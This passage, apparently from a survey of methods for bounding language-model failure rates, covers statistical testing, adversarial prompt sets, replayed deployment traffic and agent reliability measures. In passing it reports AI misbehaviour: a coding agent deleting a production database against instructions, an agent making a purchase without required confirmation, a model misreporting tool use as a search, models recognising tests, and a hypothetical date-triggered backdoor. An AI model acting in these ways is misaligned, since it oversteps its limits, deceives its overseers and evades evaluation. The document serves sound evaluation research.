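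| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |

Rain nearly eliminates Qwen2-VL's correct answers about right turns, which an average over all weather would partly hide. But the right turn was possible in every scene, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Both models also did better on the stopping question in rain. Rain may make them more cautious in general, which would help when there is a barrier ahead and hurt when the road is clear. The intervals are valid for these scenes and questions, but they are weak evidence about how well either model understands traffic.

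### Rare failures on a single prompt

If a model only rarely gives a harmful reply to a prompt, sampling will probably miss that reply. With no harmful replies in n samples, the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for the harm rate is zero and the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). The tester can't tell a model that never gives a harmful reply from one that does so once in a million runs.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, get a lower limit above zero by searching for harmful replies. All possible replies to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. The researchers first average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful example replies and over 64 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that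 tends to correlate with harm. The search then extends the partial replies that are both probable and well aligned with this direction. Whenever the judge flags one as harmful, the search adds its probability to a running total.

The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because the flagged branches don't overlap and the model supplies their exact probabilities. If the direction is poorly chosen, the search finds less of that probability, but the total is still a valid lower bound. The only assumption is that a reply, once harmful, stays harmful however it continues.

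In four experiments with small open models, plain sampling and the guided search each had a budget of about 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful replies in any setting, so its lower limit on their probability was always zero. Its upper limits ranged from 0.038 to 0.284. An upper limit of 0.264, typical of one experiment, corresponds to only 12 complete replies. The guided search also returned a lower limit of zero in two settings, but in others its lower limits reached about 1.3 in a million. At that rate, a tester using plain sampling would need roughly 750,000 samples on average to see one failure.

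This proves that harm is possible, which is useful to a developer who wants examples to train against. It does little to narrow a reliability estimate, because the true failure rate could still be anywhere between one in a million and several in a hundred. To show that a model is reliable, an assessor needs a low upper limit on the failure rate, which the guided search doesn't provide.

### Bounds from exploring the likeliest replies

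*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both limits with certainty. It explores the same kind of tree, but always continues with the most probable complete or partial reply it hasn't processed. If the reply is partial, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If it is complete, the judge classifies it. At any moment, the total probability of 1 is divided among acceptable replies, failures and unexplored branches. If these have 0.70, 0.12 and 0.18, the failure probability is between 0.12 and 0.30. The limits are valid whenever the tester stops, and more exploration can only tighten them.

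The search ends when every remaining branch has a probability below a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration reaches that point with fewer runs of the model. But the tolerance applies to each branch separately, so the remaining branches can add up to a large probability. With a tolerance of 0.001, a thousand branches with a probability of 0.0002 each would leave a fifth of the probability unexplored.

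They tested five open-weight models for three kinds of failure, using 300 prompts for each. The failures were revealing private email addresses, completing code insecurely and continuing text in a toxic way. The prompts combined ordinary benchmark requests with system prompts designed to provoke failures. A prompt counted as risky if its failure probability was certainly above 10%, and safe if it was certainly 10% or less. The table converts the published bounds on acceptable replies into bounds on failures.

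| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: mean failure bounds | Code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 0.09–0.32 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 0.21–0.43 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 0.61–1.00 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 0.68–0.97 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 0.76–0.98 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

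On code, between 40% and 54% of the prompts remained undecided. The mean bounds for toxicity are at least 0.2 apart, even though the replies were limited to 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. Longer replies have many more branches and need more computation. With these short replies, each prompt took about two minutes. Running 32 prompts at once, the researchers finished a set of 300 in under 25 minutes on one GPU, or two for the 70-billion-parameter model.

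On toxicity, *BEAVER* identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method given the same 2,500 model runs. But the sampling method also had to give bounds that hold with certainty, so it could only add up the exact probabilities of the distinct replies it had seen. An ordinary confidence interval would have done much better. The 2,500 runs are enough for about 78 replies of 32 tokens. If three quarters of them were toxic, the lower Clopper-Pearson limit would be well over half, and the tester could call the prompt risky with great confidence. Exact exploration is most useful when the model concentrates its probability on a few replies or when the tester needs certainty, and much less useful when failures are common.

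### From single prompts to an average

There are two ways to extend these bounds to a whole prompt distribution. Wadhwa and colleagues count the risky prompts in a random sample, meaning those with a failure probability above 10%, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for their share of the distribution. On the code task, 155 of the 300 sampled prompts were risky for Llama-3.3-70B, so with 95% confidence at least 46% of the distribution is risky. This share can't be used as a failure rate in the weighted sum, because it would be 100% both for a model that fails 11% of the time on every prompt and for one that always fails. The result also extends only to other combinations of the same material, which for the code task was 32 base requests.

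Chaudhary and colleagues estimate the quantity that the sum needs. They run *BEAVER* on 50 random prompts, average the lower and upper bounds, and add a margin for the sampling of prompts. The margin comes from the empirical Bernstein method, which works for any values between 0 and 1. In its standard form it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where V is the sample variance and δ is the allowed chance of error on each side. With 50 prompts and 95% confidence for both sides together, the second part alone is 0.21. It would take about 1,000 prompts to bring that down to 0.01.

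The researchers applied this to models leaking private email addresses under adversarial prompts. Averaged over ten base requests, the failure probability was between 0.24 and 0.48 for Qwen3-4B and between 0.10 and 0.61 for Llama-3.2-3B. When they instead sampled one reply per prompt and computed Clopper-Pearson intervals, the failure rate was between 0.01 and 0.06 for both models.

The two results describe different ways of running the model. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that the sampled replies came from the models' default decoding settings, which determine how a model picks each token from its probabilities. *BEAVER* uses the raw probabilities, and its guarantee doesn't extend to other settings. *BEAVER*'s higher figures are relevant to someone who downloads a model and may change its settings, but the sampled figures are much closer to what users would see on a service that keeps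 the defaults. An assessor who put the raw-probability bound for Qwen3-4B into a weighted sum for such a service would overstate that term at least fourfold.

*BEAVER* also requires the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it to test most commercial models. The sampling certificates in *Lumos* require only the model's replies.

### Harmless rewording

Most of these prompt distributions are hostile by design, but a reliability estimate for ordinary users needs ordinary variation. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) study random changes to prompts that a human reader would consider irrelevant. They change the prompt's layout in one set of tests and add typos, invisible characters or markup in another. For each task and type of change, they make 200 variants of each of 200 examples, giving 40,000 prompts.

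This design could supply the success rates that Zhao's extra layer requires, but the variants aren't 40,000 independent trials. If a model gets all the variants of an example right or all of them wrong, the tests give no more information about the task than 200 examples would. A Clopper-Pearson interval computed from all 40,000 would then be about fourteen times too narrow. The researchers also chose tasks on which rewording lowered performance by more than 1%, so their data can't show how common such sensitivity is.

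Their theory explains one way in which rewording does damage. A classifier picks an answer when an internal score passes a threshold. Random changes spread the score out, but they can also shift its average, so that many variants end up on the wrong side. Zhou and colleagues subtract a constant from the score to compensate. In the more general of their two guarantees, the score for each of m examples stays within

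$$C+\sqrt{\frac{Vm}{\varphi}}$$

of its original value, with a probability of at least 1 − φ for all of them together. C is the largest average shift and V is an upper limit on the variance. The correction reduces C but leaves the second part alone, and that part can be large. With 100 examples, a variance of 0.01 and φ at 0.05, it is about 4.5, or 45 times the standard deviation. A certificate this loose is useful only if the original scores are very far from the threshold.

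The guarantee is easy to obtain because it doesn't require correct answers. But for the same reason, it measures local robustness and not astuteness, so the answers would need a separate check before the guarantee could contribute to a failure probability.

Free-form replies have no single score to track, so Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare sets of replies. They sample several replies to the original prompt and several to the changed one, and use a second model to measure how similar in meaning each pair is. If the change has no effect, replies to different prompts should be about as similar as two replies to the original. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large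 as the real one.

In one test, Rauba and colleagues put "Act as" and a role in front of a medical question. None of the four medical roles significantly changed GPT-4's replies, but "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" did. With Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, three of the four medical roles significantly changed the replies and none of the other roles did. The researchers take such results as a sign that smaller models are less robust.

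Two sets of replies may differ significantly and both be good. The test can also find no significant difference when the model has failed, because the samples may be too small or the similarity measure may miss what matters, such as the difference between "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg". The test is best used to decide which rewordings deserve a closer look.

Text-to-image models raised the same difficulty earlier. ProTIP (Zhao and others, 2024) makes random changes to a prompt and tests whether the resulting images differ statistically from those for the original. It then estimates, with a statistical guarantee, how often such changes produce a difference. Generating images takes a lot of computation, so the method stops sampling as soon as the evidence is clear either way. The result measures only stability, so an assessor would still have to check whether the original images were any good.

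### Using a bound as one term of the weighted sum

Suppose a car's camera system uses Qwen2-VL to judge right turns, and 10% of the turns happen in heavy rain and the rest in clear weather. Weighting the intervals from the driving results by these shares gives a lower limit on the overall success rate of 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.71, and an upper limit of about 0.80. If 40% of the turns happen in heavy rain, the limits fall to 0.48 and 0.57. Each of the two original intervals can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined interval has a confidence of at least 90%.

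For this to be a failure probability in use, the simulated scenes in each kind of weather must resemble the real ones. The same applies to text. If a fraction t of the real prompts in a region are of kinds that the prompt distribution leaves out, and the rest follow it, a certified failure limit of U becomes

$$(1-t)\,U+t$$

because nothing is known about the missing prompts. With U at 0.01 and a fifth of real prompts missing, the limit rises to 0.208. To keep it below 0.02, the distribution can miss only about 1% of real use. A set of paraphrases written by another language model may well miss more than that, since people also send half-finished sentences, pasted emails and mixtures of languages.

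None of these certification studies combines its bounds with measured usage weights. Wadhwa and colleagues give equal probability to every pairing of a request with a system prompt. In *Lumos* the tester can set any probabilities, including measured ones, but Chaudhary and colleagues use distributions they constructed themselves. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

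Even with perfect weights, adding up separate guarantees gives a loose overall bound for the number of tests. Suppose an assessor divides use into 100 regions and runs 200 tests in each, with no failures. For 95% confidence in all the bounds together, each bound needs 99.95% confidence, which puts the upper limit on each region's failure probability at about 0.037. The weighted sum is then also 0.037, whatever the weights. If the assessor had drawn the same 20,000 tests directly from real use, again with no failures, the upper limit would be about 0.00015, some 250 times lower. However, the separate bounds stay valid when the mix of regions changes.

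## Sampling real use without cells

An assessor who wants only the overall failure probability can draw tasks at random from a record of what people ask the model, judge each output, and bound the failure rate from the number of failures. This doesn't require cells. The sample contains every kind of task in roughly its real proportion, so nobody has to estimate usage weights, choose a distance between prompts or guess how people reword a request.

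The precision of random testing doesn't depend on the size of the input space. For a given failure rate, ten thousand random tests give as precise an estimate for a language model that accepts almost any text as for a classifier with two inputs. Once the cell method no longer has a ready supply of labelled inputs, running a test inside a region takes about as much work as running one drawn from real use, and random sampling requires fewer assumptions.

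### From software testing to language models

Software engineers have done this since the 1980s under the name of operational testing, choosing test cases at random according to the operational profile. Language-model evaluation grew up around fixed benchmarks instead. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, connected the two by treating benchmark questions as random draws from a larger, unseen population. If a model answers a share s of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

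$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. With 900 correct answers out of 1,000, it runs from about 0.88 to 0.92.

The formula is wrong when questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large, so the test gives only about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. The same can happen with usage records if an assessor takes whole conversations, or many tasks from a few heavy users. If 30,000 test tasks come from 3,000 users, ten from each, and each user's tasks always succeed or fail together, they give only as much information as 3,000 independent tests. Drawing single tasks at random from a very large record mostly avoids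 the problem.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on a calculation that 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time. The recommendation isn't meant for proving that failures are rare. The standard error doesn't help with that either, because it is zero whenever a model passes every test, whether it took 30 tests or 30,000.

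*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), later guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, estimates of the second have wider uncertainty intervals because they account for the choice of questions. The researchers also fit a model of question difficulty to results from 22 language models, which narrows the intervals but requires more assumptions. But questions similar to a benchmark's are still not the same as the questions people actually ask, which operational sampling draws from directly.

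### How many tests a claim requires

If the failure probability is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, an assessor needs enough tests that this would happen at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Allowing for one failure raises the figure to about 47,000, and the assessor has to choose that plan before testing starts.

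Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out where this approach stops being practical. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should expect after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

so after 1,000 good hours there is an even chance of another 1,000. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours for some equipment. To expect even odds of 10⁹ good hours, an observer without prior beliefs would have to watch for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs could shorten the test, but they would have to do nearly all the work. In one of the paper's examples, someone who can test for only 10³ hours and needs a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours has to believe in the 10⁶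 from the start.

The same formula holds approximately for tasks. After 30,000 tasks without a failure, a model has a 95% chance of completing about 1,600 more without one. Its chance of getting through the next million without a failure is about 3%, which is a problem for a service that handles a million tasks a day.

Language models have an advantage over aircraft software here because a developer can run thousands of test tasks at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and accept that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. They also reject the common reading that it set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. With very long tests, they write, the main doubt moves to the test equipment and to whatever decides if an output is correct.

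For a language model, the test results depend on the judge that decides whether each output is a failure. If an automatic judge overlooks half of all failures, 30,000 tests with no reported failures support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 5,000, rather than one in 10,000. If a judge wrongly flags one good output in 1,000, it would report about 30 failures in the same number of tests for a model that made no errors.

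People can correct such a judge's estimate of the failure rate by checking a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose the judge flags 2% of 100,000 outputs as failures, and people check 2,000 of the 100,000 at random. They find 14 false alarms and 2 missed failures, so the judge's rate is too high by 12 in 2,000, or 0.6 percentage points, and the corrected failure rate is 1.4%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 3,300 human judgements alone, a modest gain for judging 98,000 more outputs. The gain depends on the judge disagreeing with people less often than the model fails. When the model fails once in 10,000 outputs, few judges will disagree with people that rarely.

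### Strata in place of cells

Random sampling can still make use of groups. Survey statisticians call them strata, and use them to get a more precise average from the same number of tests. The assessor sorts the recorded tasks into groups, draws a random sample from each, and adds up the results:

$$\hat\lambda=\sum_h W_h\hat\lambda_h,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda)=\sum_h\frac{W_h^2\,\lambda_h(1-\lambda_h)}{n_h}$$

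Here W is a group's share of the recorded tasks, λ is its failure rate, n is the number of tests in the group, and a hat marks an estimate. The first formula is the same weighted sum that the cell method uses, but tasks in a group needn't have anything in common, whereas inputs in a cell must share one correct label. Badly chosen groups make the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average, because the tests are drawn at random within each group and the shares are counted from the record.

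Suppose 90% of tasks have a failure rate of 0.001 and the other 10% have a rate of 0.05, so the overall failure probability is 0.0059. An assessor has 10,000 tests to divide between the two groups.

| Method | Tests of common tasks | Tests of risky tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 9,000 | about 1,000 | 0.00077 |
| Strata, in proportion to use | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.00075 |
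| Strata, best division | 5,660 | 4,340 | 0.00050 |
| Strata, nearly all in the risky group | 500 | 9,500 | 0.00129 |

Dividing tests among strata in proportion to use hardly helps when failures are rare. The best division helps more, since a simple random sample would need about 23,000 tests to match it. But finding that division requires a fair idea of the failure rates beforehand, and an assessor who puts too many tests in the risky stratum does worse than one who doesn't stratify at all.

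An assessor who wants a guarantee for every category needs far more tests. About 3,000 random tests without a failure are enough to say with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing the same for each of 1,000 categories takes 3,000 tests in each, or about 3 million. Each of those bounds still has a 5% chance of being wrong, so 95% confidence in all 1,000 together takes nearly 10 million tests.

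### Looking for failures while estimating their rate

When a model is usually right, most random tests succeed, and those tests don't help a developer find what to fix. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo tried to use the same tests both to estimate reliability and to find failures. Their method DeepEST, from *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), picks more of the inputs that a neural network is likely to get wrong, then corrects the estimate for the uneven selection. *DeepSample* (2024), by the same three researchers, compares a family of such techniques.

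*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) adapts DeepSample to text. Despite the title, the researchers tested only DistilBERT, a small model used here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It doesn't write free-form answers, so the study shows little about generative models. The researchers used the model's confidence, or a related measure of its uncertainty, to help choose inputs. They compared seven techniques on three datasets, using 50 to 800 tests, and repeated each experiment 30 times.

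Simple random sampling was among the most accurate techniques. Stratified sampling had the largest errors, though it exposed many more failures. On one dataset, 200 tests guided by confidence found 70 failures on average, against about 17 for random sampling. Stratified sampling should be at least as accurate as random sampling if the tests are well divided among the strata. Here, most tests probably went to inputs on which the model had low confidence, leaving too few to measure the failure rate on the rest (last row of the table above).

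Another technique, which samples uncertain inputs more often, records even more failures, an average of about 350 in 800 tests on the same dataset. Many of these are repeats, because the technique can draw a review more than once and the model gets only about 141 of the dataset's 1,821 reviews wrong. A developer looking for new failures to learn from would get far fewer than 350.

### Replaying real conversations

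OpenAI has randomly sampled real use to test generative models, on a much larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random points in recent ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after the user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

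One advantage of real conversations is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. When asked to identify evaluations, GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9% of the samples from every conventional test suite. It flagged 5.1% of the replayed conversations, almost the same as the 5.4% for real traffic.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were mixed. These are five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

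| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Over all 20 categories, the replay was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. But among the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay gave the closer forecast in eight.

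The largest errors had little to do with which conversations were sampled. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from those in real use, because the test system didn't reproduce the real one exactly. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies with a different software pipeline from the one that serves real users, a problem they have since addressed. They calculate that if the two systems had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so drawing more conversations would have made the calculator forecast more precise but not more accurate.

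They also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the 3/p rule would give a limit of about one in 230,000 for a failure that never appeared. They claimed only that they would detect new problems occurring more than about once in 35,000 replies. They assumed their audit needs ten examples to notice a new problem, and allowed for up to ten new problems at once.

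Assessors outside the company rarely have access to such conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data, but they are still useful to an outsider who has no other evidence.

Neither source helps much with very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, as in stratified sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to replies to a single prompt. They make unsafe versions of a model that produce harmful replies more often, and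 use them to estimate how often the original would produce such replies. In this technique, called importance sampling, a harmful reply that is a thousand times more likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate can be far more precise than one from plain sampling, but it may miss kinds of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

### Rare categories and changes in use

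Defenders of partitions object that an average can hide a small, dangerous category. Suppose one task in 2,000 is a question about a child's dose of medicine, and the model gets all of these wrong but everything else right. Its failure probability is 0.0005, which is within a target of one in 1,000. A sample of 3,000 random tests has a 22% chance of containing no such question, and the model would then pass with no failures. More random tests would expose the problem, but they wouldn't change the verdict, because the model does meet the target. OpenAI accepts part of this objection. In its own comparison, it recommends traditional targeted tests for severe risks that are rare in use, and replayed traffic for problems above a certain frequency.

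The other objection is that the result applies only to the mix of tasks in the record, a limit that Littlewood and Strigini pointed out for ordinary software. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the extreme case of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of earlier conversations would reveal the problem, but it could affect every task from that year on.

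Smaller changes in use can also undermine a reliability claim. Imagine that 30,000 random tests produce no failures, supporting a claim that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000, and that 30 of those tests belong to a category with 0.1% of all use. Thirty successes leave an upper limit of about 0.095 on that category's failure rate. If the category grows to 5% of use, it alone could add 0.0048 to the overall failure probability, which is 48 times the original claim.

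The assessor could draw another 30,000 tasks from the new mix. Running 3,000 tests inside the growing category would take less work and, if they all succeeded, would cut the category's possible contribution to 0.00005. But someone would have to have noticed the category and be able to tell which tasks belong to it.

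## The case against a single failure probability

Task categories, prompt distributions and random samples of real use are all used to estimate the probability that a model fails on its next task. Some researchers doubt that anyone can define this probability yet for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as web browsers and databases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view and proposes twelve separate measures instead.

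In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A simple failure rate counts that as one failure, the same as a badly formatted reply. Other systems have also failed in real use. OpenAI's Operator, told to find cheap eggs, bought some for $31.43 without the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguards required. New York City's business chatbot gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked the same question.

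### Three missing conditions

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition needs three things that agents don't yet have:

- **An agreed notion of failure.** An agent may change the right booking without checking the customer's identity, so the outcome is correct but the way it got there is unsafe.
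- **A task distribution.** Agents meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. In terms of the formula for λ, there is no Op(x) to weight the failures by.
- **A fixed environment.** The software, the data and the users' behaviour keep changing around the agent.

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent based on GPT-4o handled retail tasks for customers played by a second language model. Its success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between customers played by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and those played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the agent and the tasks were the same. A task distribution for such an agent therefore has to include how customers behave as well as what they want.

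Even where a failure probability exists, it leaves out things a user needs to know. Suppose one agent always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and fails on the rest, while another has a 60% chance of succeeding on every task. Both have a failure probability of 0.4. But a company can learn which tasks the first agent handles and give the rest to people, which it can't do with the second.

### Twelve measures

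The measures fall into four groups, which Rabanser and colleagues took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each measure is meant to run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Group | Measure | How it is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Agreement between repeated runs of a task on success or failure (formula below) |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action (Jensen-Shannon divergence) |
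| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that would have to change to turn one run into another |
| Consistency | Resources | e to the power −v, where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected tool failures, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
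| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, with tasks grouped by confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | The share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) |
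| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation |

Rabanser and colleagues want these to measure reliability separately from capability. They score the outcome consistency of a single task as

$$1-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\epsilon}$$

where p̂ is the share of a task's K runs that succeed, σ̂² is the sample variance of the results, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An agent's outcome consistency is the average over all its tasks. The researchers divide by p̂(1 − p̂) to remove the effect of accuracy.

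This doesn't work as intended. When each result is 0 or 1, the sample variance always equals K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂), so the fraction is practically the same for every task with mixed results. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree and −0.25 if they don't, whether the split is four to one or three to two. The measure therefore depends only on how often all the runs agree, which depends on capability. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of success on every run, all five runs agree on 59% of tasks. At 99%, they agree on 95%.

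The Brier score has a similar problem. An agent that reports its overall success rate as its confidence on every task gives no information about individual tasks, yet it scores 0.75 when it is right half the time and 0.91 when it is right 90% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score as the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Their safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent with low-severity violations in 20% of tasks scores 0.95, the same as an agent with high-severity violations in 5%, so even this score needs to be read alongside the probability and severity behind it.

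### What the experiments found

The first version of the study tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A later version covers 15, the newest from May 2026. The models worked on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

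Each agent attempted every task five times, with its randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also used GPT-4o to reword each task in five ways, injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents afterwards to rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose steadily from older to newer models, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Even with the randomness setting at zero, agents often succeeded at a task in one run and failed in the next. They tended to use the same types of action in each run, but in a different order. Most handled tool failures and changed formats well, but several lost much of their accuracy on GAIA when questions were reworded.

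Newer models' confidence came closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, though, how well their confidence predicted which tasks they would get wrong mostly stayed the same or got worse. For most models on τ-bench, choosing the answers with the highest confidence was no better than choosing at random. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

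These results show that a rising success rate doesn't guarantee improvement in everything else users care about. They are less useful for ranking models, because a proportion measured on only 26 tasks can have a standard error of almost 0.1, and because each benchmark used a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools).

Results from ordinary question-answering tests also support the point about averages. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the median model answered 93.8% of questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 77.8% reliably across different wordings. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the figures were 70.6% and 46.1%.

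### An average that describes no user

A pooled success rate can also misdescribe every person it covers, as in the example of GPT-4o users who each brought only one kind of reading question. A simpler case shows how the error grows with the length of a run. Suppose half of a model's users bring it tasks that always succeed, and the other half bring tasks that succeed 80% of the time. The pooled success rate is 0.9. If someone draws ten tasks at random from the whole mix, the chance that all of them succeed is

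$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$$

If users instead stay with their own kind of task, the chance of ten successes is 1 for the first group and 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, for the second. The average over users is about 0.55. The pooled calculation is too low for the population, far too low for the first group, and three times too high for the second.

The gap widens over longer runs. The pooled formula gives a 0.5% chance of fifty successes in a row, but half of all users will have them. A user's past results also help predict the next one, even though no task affects the next. Someone with ten successes has a 90% chance of belonging to the first group, so their next task has a 98% chance of success.

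*ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines pass^k as the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. Calculating pass^k from an average over easy and hard tasks can introduce the same error.

The example counts against a pooled failure probability, but not against failure probabilities in general. Separate probabilities of 0 for the first group and 0.2 for the second correctly predict every result in the example.

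### Claims for stated users

Zhao draws the same lesson in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, which compares five estimation problems on ten points. The table shows three of those points.

| System | One trial | How the assessor identifies a failure | What can make trials dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | A toss | By looking | Little, if the tosses are alike |
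| Safety-critical software | A demand on a safety function | Specification and logs | Incomplete resets |
| Image classifier | A prediction | Reference labels, which may be wrong | Duplicate or related images |
| Autonomous vehicle | A trip, mile or hour | Recorded data and expert review | Shared routes and weather |
| Language-model service | A task or conversation | Rules, people or models, which may disagree | Shared users, history and memory |

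Each problem in the last row has a counterpart in a row above. Zhao concludes that language models need more careful modelling, "not a different meaning of reliability", and keeps HIP-LLM's definition, which defines reliability over a run of future tasks.

A reliability claim has to state who the users are, which version of the service they use, what counts as one task, which failures count and how serious they must be. It also needs a maximum failure probability, a confidence level, a period of validity and the changes that would require a new assessment. In Zhao's example, a customer-support model handles billing disputes. A serious failure means materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details or a false report that the dispute is resolved. The model is accepted only if the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain such a failure.

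In Zhao's invented figures, the estimated rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance. Those figures would fit 12 failures in 667 independent conversations. At the same failure rate, the company would need about 1,500 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%.

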